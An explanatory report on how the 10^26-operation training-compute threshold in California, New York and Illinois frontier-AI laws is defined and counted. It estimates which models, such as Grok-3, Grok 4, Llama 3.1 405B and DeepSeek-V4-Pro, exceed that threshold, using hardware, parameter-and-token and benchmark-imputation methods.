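# Which AI models and developers exceed the 10^26 operations threshold in US state laws

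## The legal test and how training operations are counted

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on the developers of the largest artificial intelligence models. All three laws use the same threshold, 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) arithmetic operations to train a model. An operation is a single step, such as one addition or one multiplication. During training, computers run the model over a great deal of data and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The total number of operations this takes is the model's training compute.

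A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier model" under the three statutes, and the company that trained it has duties that other AI companies do not. No state agency has published a list of these models, and most developers do not disclose their training compute. Determining which models exceed the threshold therefore requires estimating their training operations as the statutes define them.

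### The three laws and their dates

California Governor Gavin Newsom approved Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI.

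Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025, the date of its sponsor's release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025). She had already agreed with the legislature to change the act, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced most of its content. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives that date and describes the amendments as aligning the act with California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

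Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the Illinois General Assembly sent its own bill, SB 315, to the governor on 26 June 2026, and he signed it on 6 July. The law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its main duties for the biggest developers, including a yearly outside audit, begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

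In October 2026, only California's law is in force. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in the spring that California's and New York's laws could both be prime targets of a presidential order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. The definitions in the three state laws match almost word for word, so it makes little difference which one is used to sort models.

### The model test

A frontier model must be a foundation model. The California Legislature defined a foundation model as one that is "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini fit this definition. A system that only forecasts the weather probably would not, however many operations its training used.

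The second half of the test defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Here "computing power" means the total number of operations, although engineers usually use the term for a speed. A slow cluster running for a year can therefore reach the same figure as a fast one running for a month.

"Integer or floating-point" refers to the two ways computers store numbers, as whole numbers or with a movable decimal point. The definition doesn't adjust for precision, so a calculation on 8-bit numbers counts as much as one on 32-bit numbers, even though it is less precise. It also has no test of ability, so it can include a badly trained model above the threshold and exclude an excellent one trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. A model above the threshold qualifies whether the company sells it or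 keeps it for internal use.

Later training counts towards the total. Developers normally train a model on broad data in a long first stage, called pre-training, and then shape it in further stages, called post-training. Post-training includes fine-tuning, which is more training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a good score. Under California's text, the total covers the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. The amended RAISE Act, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), and the Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* have the same rule in the same words.

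Developers often build several releases on one pre-trained base. Under this rule, the count for each release includes the operations used to train the base plus any the developer has since added. A model somewhat under 10^26 operations can therefore have a successor above the threshold, even if the developer doesn't repeat the pre-training.

The definition does not mention the small models that researchers train to test ideas before a big run, big runs that fail and are abandoned, or the use of existing models to write training text for new ones. Because it concerns the operations with which a given model "was trained", the natural reading leaves out experiments and abandoned runs, and outside estimators usually leave them out too. It is less clear whether the computation used to write training text counts. The word "include" in the rule on later training suggests that the list is not complete,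 so this computation might count, and New York's regulator, the Department of Financial Services, will have the power to make rules under the act. The answer could decide whether a model at 9 × 10^25 operations exceeds the threshold, but a model at 5 × 10^26 exceeds it either way.

### The developer test

The duties apply to developers, who can qualify before a training run passes the threshold. In California and New York, a frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. A company that starts a run planned for 2 × 10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer from the first day, months before the count passes 10^26. Illinois uses the present tense ("trains, or initiates the training of") and does not mention intention, but its definition also covers a developer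 whose run has only begun.

The second part of the definition matters for companies that adapt other people's models. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and releases it for anyone to download, and a smaller firm fine-tunes it with another 10^24. The adapted model's total is above the threshold, but the smaller firm did not itself use that much computing power, so under the California and New York wording it does not seem to be a frontier developer. A regulator might interpret the text differently. The position is clearer for firms that do no training. Companies that only use, host or license models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains in its analysis of the New York amendments.

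A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is controlled by the same owner. A laboratory with no revenue is therefore a large frontier developer if its parent company's revenue was above $500 million. An independent start-up that trains a very large model does not become one until the year after its revenue passes that amount. All frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new frontier model and report serious incidents, and large ones must also publish and follow a safety framework.

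A developer's size has to be reassessed each January because the revenue test covers one calendar year. The phrase "has trained" has no time limit, so a developer that exceeded the 10^26 operations threshold in 2024 or 2025 met that part of the California definition when the law took effect.

New York's RAISE Act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state", a condition that a product on the open internet easily meets. It exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium, and accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research. California's SB 53 has no such academic exemption and no express limit to models or developers in the state, so it may reach beyond California's borders, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

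### What New York dropped

Older descriptions of the RAISE Act can give the wrong list of covered models, because the version that Hochul signed in December 2025 had a different test. The original bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required both more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. Compute cost meant the price of the computing for the final training run, at average published US cloud prices when training began. The bill also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million, with no minimum number of operations. Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one or on its output.

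The amended text has neither test. Its definition of a frontier model consists of the foundation-model condition, the 10^26 figure and the rule on later training, and its list of definitions does not mention distillation. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* also reports that the final act follows California on which models it covers. A cheap run above 10^26 operations is now covered, where the cost test might have exempted it. Small distilled models, which are often the versions of a company's technology that most people use, are no longer covered unless they exceed 10^26 operations themselves.

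New York also changed the developer test. The original bill applied to "large developers", defined as those that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. It would have covered a heavily funded company with few sales, but the amended act's stricter duties depend on revenue, so such a company escapes them.

### Where the figure came from

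The 10^26 threshold first appeared in US policy in President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. The order required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and it set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Both thresholds applied until the Secretary of Commerce set technical conditions to replace them. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before that happened.

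By then, California Senator Scott Wiener had used the number in SB 1047, his 2024 bill, which paired it with a training cost of more than $100 million. New York's first version later used the same pairing. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53, also by Wiener. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor", with transparency as its main tool. The new bill kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the cost condition. The threshold, which began as a federal stopgap, is now a permanent part of three state laws.

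### Counting from the size of the model and its data

There are two standard ways to work out training compute. One starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, and developers measure training data in tokens. The 6 is approximately the number of operations needed per parameter for each token. As the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The computer then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change to reduce the error, which takes about twice as much work, or four operations.

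Only active parameters count. Many recent models consist of numerous sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. A model with a trillion parameters, all active, reaches 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. If only 50 billion of those parameters were active for any one token, it would need about 333 trillion tokens. An estimate of compute based on total parameters can therefore be twenty times too high.

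The formula is an approximation. It omits part of the work of relating a text's tokens to one another, which is small for short passages and grows with length. It also omits repeated calculations. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them during the backward pass. In the extreme case, this adds a full extra forward pass and raises the count from six operations per parameter per token to eight. The statutes have no exception for repeated operations, so a strict count would seem to include them, which could raise the total by up to a third over the usual estimate.

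Reinforcement learning needs a separate calculation. The model generates attempts, which takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and is then trained on them, which takes about six. If a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens and is trained on each of them once, the total is 8 × 10^24 operations, or 8% of the legal threshold. Developers seldom publish how many tokens they generate at this stage, so an estimate based on pre-training data alone is best read as a minimum.

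### Counting from the hardware

The other method starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second. Utilization is the fraction of that peak a training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips wait for data and for each other, and some break down.

Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers used for their 2024 and 2025 models, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has a peak of about 10^20 operations a second, and at 40% utilization it performs about 4 × 10^19. At that rate, it would reach 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

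The answer moves in proportion to each input:

| H100 chips | Days to 10^26 at 30% utilization | At 40% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 386 | 289 | 231 |
| 25,000 | 154 | 116 | 93 |
| 50,000 | 77 | 58 | 46 |
| 100,000 | 39 | 29 | 23 |
| 200,000 | 19 | 14 | 12 |

A company with 10,000 H100 chips would have to use all of them for most of a year to reach the threshold, and few would want to, since the model would be out of date by the time it was released. With 100,000 chips, it would take about a month. The H100 can also run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and because the laws count operations the same way at any precision, training in 8-bit could reach the threshold in as little as half the time.

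The example works out to about 69 million chip-hours. If all 10^26 operations came from the final training run, the run would exceed the $100 million threshold in New York's abandoned cost test only if an H100 rented for more than about $1.44 an hour. At $2 an hour, the run would cost $139 million and the original act would have covered the model; at $1, it would cost $69 million and the model would not have been covered. As computing gets cheaper, a cost test exempts more and more models above 10^26 operations, which a test based only on operations would still cover.

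In principle the two methods should agree on the same training run, so each can be used to check the other when a developer has published enough for both. The first method needs the number of active parameters and training tokens, which developers of downloadable models often publish but developers of closed models rarely do. The second needs to know how many chips were used to train the model and for how long, and the size of a company's data center gives only an upper limit on the number of chips. If the estimates of parameters and tokens are both twice the true values, the result is four times too high, which is enough to wrongly put a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations above the 10^26 threshold.

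## Models whose compute can be calculated from hardware or from size and data

The evidence on training compute is strongest when a developer has published most of the inputs to one of the two formulas. This is usually the hardware formula for closed models and the formula based on model size and training data for downloadable ones. Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit research institute, has used both formulas in building a public database of more than 3,200 machine-learning systems.

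In *Estimation*, the methods section of its database documentation, Epoch AI prefers to calculate compute from model size and data because the hardware formula usually requires guessing utilization. Epoch considers 30% to 50% utilization typical for large runs. Like the statutes, it does not adjust for numerical precision. Epoch includes pre-training and any pre-trained base model in its training compute figure but lists fine-tuning in a separate column. The statutes add all of these together, so an Epoch figure can be somewhat lower than the legal total.

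### Grok-3

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok-3 on 17 February 2025. It was the first model in Epoch AI's data with an estimate above 10^26 operations. *Compute-intensive models*, a table from the Epoch database, puts it at 4.64 × 10^26. The entry rests on the training time of a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips and on xAI's statements comparing Grok-3 with earlier models.

Fortune (2024) reported that xAI brought Colossus, its data center in Tennessee, online over the Labor Day weekend of 2024 with 100,000 H100s. The length of the training run is less certain than the size of the cluster. The personal blog post *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights* says pre-training finished in early January 2025, about 125 days after Colossus started. That is a maximum for pre-training, since xAI may not have used every chip from the first day. R&D World cites a reported total of about 200 million GPU-hours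 (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), which is 83 days on 100,000 chips.

With the H100's exact 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second and 40% utilization, the longer run comes to:

100,000 chips × 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second × 0.40 × 10.8 million seconds ≈ 4.3 × 10^26

The table shows how the result, in units of 10^26 operations, changes with the two uncertain inputs. The 15% column is a deliberately pessimistic case, taken from the bottom of the range that Epoch AI assumes for pre-training in a separate analysis of research and training costs.

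| Length of run on 100,000 H100s | 15% utilization | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 days | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 125 days | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 5.3 |

Every cell in the table is above the threshold. Epoch's estimate of 4.64 × 10^26 operations would require 43% utilization over 125 days, which is ordinary, or 65% over 83 days, which is higher than large runs normally achieve. If the figure of 200 million GPU-hours is right, either xAI did part of the training in faster 8-bit arithmetic or Epoch's estimate is too high. A range of 2 to 5 × 10^26 fits the hardware evidence better than a single number.

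xAI's statements give a second route to the answer, but a weaker one. Tom's Hardware quoted Musk's announcement: "Pretraining is now complete with 10X more compute than Grok 2." Epoch used a later xAI figure of around 15 times. xAI also said that Grok-2 took more compute than GPT-4, the OpenAI model of March 2023, which Epoch puts at 2.1 × 10^25. Multiplying that by 10 gives 2.1 × 10^26, and by 15 about 3.2 × 10^26. Both are minimums if the GPT-4 figure is right. OpenAI never published one, though, and Epoch's 90% confidence interval runs from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25. Ten times the bottom of that interval is 8.2 × 10^25, just under the threshold, so the comparison alone would not settle the matter.

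Epoch's figure for Grok-2, 2.96 × 10^25, seems a better starting point, and multiplying it by 15 gives 4.4 × 10^26. But Epoch derived the Grok-2 figure partly from Grok-3, so the agreement between them is weak evidence. Chip counts are a more independent check. Musk said that Grok-2 used around 20,000 H100s, according to TweakTown's *Elon Musk says training next-gen Grok 3 will require 100,000 NVIDIA H100*. At 40% utilization, those chips would need 43 days to perform 2.96 × 10^25 operations, which is a plausible length for a training run. On that basis, Grok-3 had five times as many chips for two to three times as long, which roughly matches "10 to 15 times" the compute.

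This estimate depends on xAI's account of its own hardware, and xAI had commercial reasons to make its training run sound large. But the margin is wide, since utilization would have had to average less than 14% over the 83 days to keep the total under 10^26 operations. Grok-3 is the clearest case of a closed model above the legal threshold.

### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. A summary of findings that Epoch AI had on its site in September 2026 names it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. "Known" limits that claim considerably, because most developers of large closed models release neither their chip counts nor their training times.

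The estimate for Grok 4 is less certain than the one for Grok-3 because it also depends on assumptions about how much xAI scaled up its training resources. Epoch AI puts Grok 4's training at 246 million H100-hours, "based on known details about Grok-3's training resources" and those assumptions. It warns that xAI's public statements are "often vague" and that the uncertainty is significant. At 16-bit precision and 30% to 50% utilization, 246 million H100-hours is 2.6 to 4.4 × 10^26 operations. Reaching 5 × 10^26 would require 57% utilization, so that figure is more likely too high than too low, like the one for Grok-3.

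Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said it used 10 times as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. The amount depends on how much of Grok 3's 4.6 × 10^26 operations went to reinforcement learning, which the ratio doesn't show. If the share was 1%, Grok 4's reinforcement learning used 4.6 × 10^25 operations, or about 9% of Grok 4's total. If the share was 5%, it used 2.3 × 10^26, or nearly half.

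The lower figure fits the other numbers better. Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours are 46 million more than the 200 million reported for Grok-3. Reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently because the model spends much of the time writing out its attempts, and Epoch AI assumes a utilization of only 5% to 20% for it. If all 46 million extra hours went to reinforcement learning, they produced between 0.8 and 3.3 × 10^25 operations. Adding that to Epoch's figure for Grok-3 gives 4.7 to 5.0 × 10^26, close to its total for Grok 4. This is a reconstruction from rounded numbers, and the gap between the two totals is far smaller than the error in either. It still suggests that a training stage can take up a large share of the chip time but only a small share of the operations, which are the unit used in the statutory thresholds.

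Epoch's total of 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4 probably already includes pre-training on the scale of Grok-3's, because Epoch's rule is to include a pre-trained base and it scaled the H100-hours up from Grok-3's. It should therefore not be added to the 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3. If xAI built Grok 4 on the Grok-3 base, the legal count for Grok 4 starts with the compute used to pre-train Grok-3, which was probably already above 10^26. If xAI pre-trained a new base of similar size, the result is the same. Grok 4 would be below the threshold only if Grok-3 was too and xAI then added very little.

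### Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is the best-documented large model of its generation. It is a dense model, which means that all of its 405 billion parameters are active for every token, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25

Meta's paper gives the same total, and the hardware formula is consistent with it. Meta used 16,384 H100s, and R&D World puts the run at about 31 million GPU-hours. At full speed, the chips could have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations in that time, so a total of 3.8 × 10^25 implies a utilization of 34%, which is within Epoch's normal range.

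Llama 3.1 405B reached 38% of the legal threshold. A model of the same size would cross the threshold after training on 41 trillion tokens. The following year, Meta was training a larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released. Epoch AI estimated Behemoth's training compute at 5.2 × 10^25 operations from its parameter count and data, but marked the figure as preliminary and listed the model as still in training. The estimate is about half the threshold, so Meta would have had to train Behemoth for roughly twice as long as Epoch assumed to make it a frontier model.

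### Open-weight models of 2025 and 2026

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Since mid-2025, Chinese companies have released many of the strongest open-weight models, and nearly all of these models use only a few of their expert subnetworks to process each token.

The inputs for DeepSeek's V4 series come from two documents. DeepSeek (2026), the model card dated April 2026, gives the size of both models but not their training compute or number of training tokens. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the token counts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and the company trained it on 33 trillion tokens. Six times 49 billion times 33 trillion is 9.7 × 10^24 operations, slightly less than a tenth of the threshold. The smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, comes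 to about a fortieth of the threshold.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, trained Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to its paper *Kimi K2* (2025). The model's successor, Kimi K3, has 104 billion active parameters, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The table assumes that Moonshot trained K3 on as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, so the K3 row is an illustration, not an estimate.

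*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open-source models unrelated to Kimi K2. One has 375 billion parameters and was pre-trained on about 15.1 trillion tokens. The table counts all of its parameters as active, so its compute figure is an upper limit.

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Operations | Share of 10^26 | Tokens needed for 10^26 (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
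| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 | 15.6 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% | 41 |
| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | 340 | 9 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 18% | 49 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 | 15.5 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3% | 521 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 | 32 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5% | 1,282 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 | 33 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 10% | 340 |
| K2-Horizon 375B (2026) | at most 375 | 15.1 | at most 3.4 × 10^25 | at most 34% | at least 44 |
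| Kimi K3 (2026) | 104 | 33 (assumed) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% | 160 |

The newest models are not the closest to the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times as many operations to train as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which came out almost two years later and was trained on twice as much data. V4-Pro took fewer operations because it has fewer active parameters, meaning those used for each token. If it had used all 1.6 trillion of its parameters for every token, training on the same data would have taken 3.2 × 10^26 operations, more than three times the threshold for a frontier model.

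Developers are still finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its base model performs on a par with V4-Pro's while activating substantially fewer parameters, and credits part of the gain to better selection of training data. Moonshot claims that K3's overall scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times K2's. A company that makes such gains may stay under a compute threshold for longer than its products would suggest. It may also use the saved compute to train a larger model, as Moonshot did when it more than tripled the number of active parameters between K2 and K3.

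Under the formula, a model exceeds the threshold if its active parameters in billions multiplied by its training tokens in trillions come to more than about 16,700. The product is 1,617 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 6,318 for Llama 3.1 405B. A model trained on 33 trillion tokens would need about 505 billion active parameters to cross the threshold. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens for a model trained partly for Korean. With that many tokens, a model would need 1.3 trillion active parameters, which is more than the total parameters of most open-weight models.

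Token counts from different developers are not quite comparable. Motif's tokenizer cuts text into longer pieces than most, and according to the report, its 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers compared. The formula should use the developer's own count, because the model does its arithmetic once for each token it receives.

### GLM, MiMo, Qwen, Mistral and Nemotron

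Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Mistral Large 4 and the largest current models in Alibaba's Qwen and Nvidia's Nemotron families are missing from the table. They can be judged only by comparison with their predecessors and with similar models, which is weaker evidence than a calculation.

Judging from the similar models, the totals are probably well below the threshold. The Decoder reports that GLM-5.1, an earlier release in Zhipu's series, has 754 billion parameters in total. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models activate between 3% and 5% of their parameters for each token. At that rate, GLM-5.1 would have 23 to 38 billion active parameters and need about 440 to 740 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations. The largest training set in the table is 33 trillion tokens. A similar open-weight model would need a training set several times larger than any listed here, or several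 passes through one of those, to reach the threshold.

The predecessors leave more room for doubt. Epoch has figures for models that four of these companies released in 2024, and the quality of the inputs varies a good deal:

- Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B took 1.8 × 10^25 operations, from a published size and a published number of tokens. A successor would need 5.6 times as much to cross.
- Mistral Large 2, from the French company Mistral AI, has 123 billion parameters, but its data is undisclosed. Epoch arrived at 2.1 × 10^25 from the likely cluster, the probable increase over Mistral's previous model and a test score. A successor would need 4.7 times as much.
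- Zhipu's GLM-4 saw ten trillion tokens. Epoch's 1.2 × 10^25 depends on a guess, with no source behind it, that the model had 200 billion parameters. A successor would need about eight times as much.
- Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24. A successor would need about 13 times as much.

Increases of that size were normal in the industry. Using data up to January 2025, Epoch AI found that the compute of the ten largest Chinese models at any given time had grown 2.9-fold a year since late 2021, against 4.8-fold a year for the largest models elsewhere. A developer that multiplied its compute by 4.8 each year could have gone from the compute of Mistral Large 2 to the threshold in about a year. So the growth trend does not rule out that Mistral Large 4 or the largest Nemotron exceeds the threshold, and the argument that they fall below it depends on how many parameters they activate.

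DeepSeek's published figures put one of China's leading developers at a tenth of the threshold in 2026. They are much better evidence than the growth trend of 2.9-fold a year, which would also have taken leading Chinese developers past the threshold by about now. That projection starts from Doubao-pro, a closed ByteDance model from October 2024 that Epoch AI's table lists at 2.5 × 10^25 operations, and reaches 10^26 early in 2026. The starting figure is poor because it combines a reported 500 billion parameters with a data set size that Epoch worked out from a claim that ByteDance had about 500 terabytes of text and used a tenth of it. The database labels the entry speculative, but Epoch's separate list of large models marks the same number as high-precision, which the inputs do not justify.

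### What the size-and-data formula leaves out

The table counts one pass of ordinary training over the stated tokens, but the total under the state laws can be higher. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a good model for testing how much higher, because its developer has described the training process in detail.

Post-training is the most obvious omission. According to DeepSeek's V4-Pro page on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, the company first used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to turn the base model into several expert models, each for one field. It then trained a single final model to reproduce what the experts had learned. Third-party research notes on Moonshot's model, *Kimi K3*, describe a similar process with nine experts. The statutes do not specify whether the compute used to train those nine experts counts towards the final model's total.

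Post-training compute is unlikely to put V4-Pro over the threshold. Without it, the model is about 9 × 10^25 operations short. At eight operations per active parameter for each token of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek would have had to process 230 trillion tokens in post-training to make up the difference, seven times the size of the pre-training set. Until recently, developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI. That ratio has since shifted, but nothing in DeepSeek's account suggests that V4-Pro's post-training used far more compute than its pre-training.

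Repeated data can cause a larger error. If a developer publishes the size of its data set but trains on it twice, using that size in the formula gives half the true figure, because the formula needs the total tokens processed, including repeats. For Nemotron-4 340B, Epoch could not tell whether the last trillion of the nine trillion tokens was new text or a partial second pass, but the count is the same either way. DeepSeek's report describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens and training on 33 trillion, which leaves little room for repetition. V4-Pro would have needed about ten passes over its corpus to cross the 10^26 threshold.

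The formula also leaves out the compute used to produce synthetic data, meaning training text generated by other models. The statutes may or may not count this compute. The copy of Epoch's field list on DataHub has one column for post-training compute and another for the compute used to generate synthetic or distilled data. If a model the size of V4-Pro had generated all 33 trillion of V4-Pro's training tokens, which is far more than any developer has claimed, that would add 3.2 × 10^24 operations at two operations per active parameter for each token. This is a third of the pre-training total. A dense model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would add 2.7 × 10^25 operations instead, bringing the total to little more than a third of the threshold.

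Finally, repeated calculations add to the total, but DeepSeek's engineers avoided them for the steps that take the most compute, so the addition should be well below the one-third maximum. They also reported sudden failures in training, which they could sometimes fix by going back to a saved version and continuing from there. Each return repeats operations that are not included in the token count. DeepSeek doesn't give the number of returns, but a company would not have finished a run in which repeated work made up most of the operations.

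A generous allowance for all of this would add a third for recalculation, another third for synthetic data, and post-training as large as pre-training, multiplying the table's figures by about 2.7. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would rise to 2.6 × 10^25, a quarter of the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B would almost exactly reach the threshold, but only because the allowance includes post-training about 100 times larger than was usual in 2024.

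Of the open-weight models in the table, Kimi K3 could most plausibly become a frontier model through a larger data set and heavy post-training. Its training compute comes to 5.5 × 10^25 operations with the assumed 33 trillion tokens, and would exceed 10^26 with 60 trillion. Such a jump seems unlikely, since Kimi K2's training set was a quarter of that size.

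## Models whose compute is inferred from scores, costs and prices

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely publish the size of their closed models or the amount of text and hardware used to train them, so outsiders lack the numbers for either formula. Epoch AI has published estimates for some of these models, based on test scores, remarks about cost or comparisons with other models. Several estimates are close to 10^26 operations, and the errors are often large enough to move a model across the threshold.

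### Estimating compute from test scores

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions for AI models. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, so a score carries some information about compute. Benchmark imputation uses this relationship in reverse. Epoch AI describes the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Collect benchmark scores for models with known training compute. The benchmarks include MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.
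2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute. The score rises slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off as it nears the maximum.
3. Take a model with unknown compute, find its score on each curve and read off the compute that corresponds to it.
4. Use the median of these readings as the estimate.

If a model's scores on three benchmarks corresponded to 2 × 10^25, 4 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^25 operations, for example, the estimate would be the median, 4 × 10^25. Using the median keeps one unusual score from distorting the result.

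The estimate depends heavily on the choice of comparison models. Because training becomes more efficient over time, a curve fitted to old models would overestimate a new model's compute. Epoch AI therefore used only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. The estimate assumes that the model in question is about as efficient as the comparison group, and it will be too low if the developer used compute less efficiently.

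To test the method, Epoch left out models with known compute, fitted the curves without them and estimated their compute from their scores. The last three rows come from a harder test that left out the whole Llama 3 family at once.

| Model left out | Known compute | Estimate from scores | Estimate divided by known compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
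| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. With an error of 2.2, a model estimated at 6 × 10^25 operations could have used anywhere from 2.7 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26, so imputation can't show whether a model that close to the 10^26 threshold exceeds it.

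The two estimates for the largest model in the test look better, at 0.7 and 1.2 times the true value, but they cover only one model, and its compute was only 38% of the 10^26 threshold. Score errors also matter more for strong models, because near the top of an S-shaped curve, a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in compute. An error of one percentage point at a score of 95% shifts the estimate about five times as far, on a logarithmic scale, as the same error at 50%.

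### Why imputation stops in early 2025

Epoch does not use imputation for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, is an early example. These models use extra computation each time they answer a question, which raises their scores without any increase in training compute. Curves fitted to ordinary models would therefore overestimate their training compute.

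Epoch also left out Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, because Google released it later than the comparison models and probably trained it more efficiently. Epoch lists Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o1, o3 and GPT-4.1 as likely above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state threshold, but gives no compute estimate for any of them. It has a training compute figure for only 38% of the 3,731 models in a recent edition of its database. Since most leading models released after early 2025 are reasoning models, imputation is mainly useful for the generation before them.

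Epoch looks for large models by reviewing releases from companies with enough hardware and searching public leaderboards for high scores. These methods would miss a model that a company keeps for internal use, although the state laws would still cover it.

Video generators have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compares their output. People preferred videos from OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 to those from Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly under 10^25 operations to train, and Epoch concluded that Sora and Veo 2 probably took more. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch used a range of 10^24 to 10^26 operations for Sora Turbo, with a 10% chance that the true figure was higher. Even if Sora Turbo did exceed 10^26, a system that only makes videos probably is not "designed for generality of output", as the statutes require of a foundation model.

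### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In its list of large models, Epoch AI estimates that it used 6.4 × 10^25 operations, about two-thirds of the threshold, but marks the figure as low-precision. A note on the same list groups GPT-4.5 with Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26 operations) as examples of "next-generation" compute. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and the hardware evidence favors the higher one.

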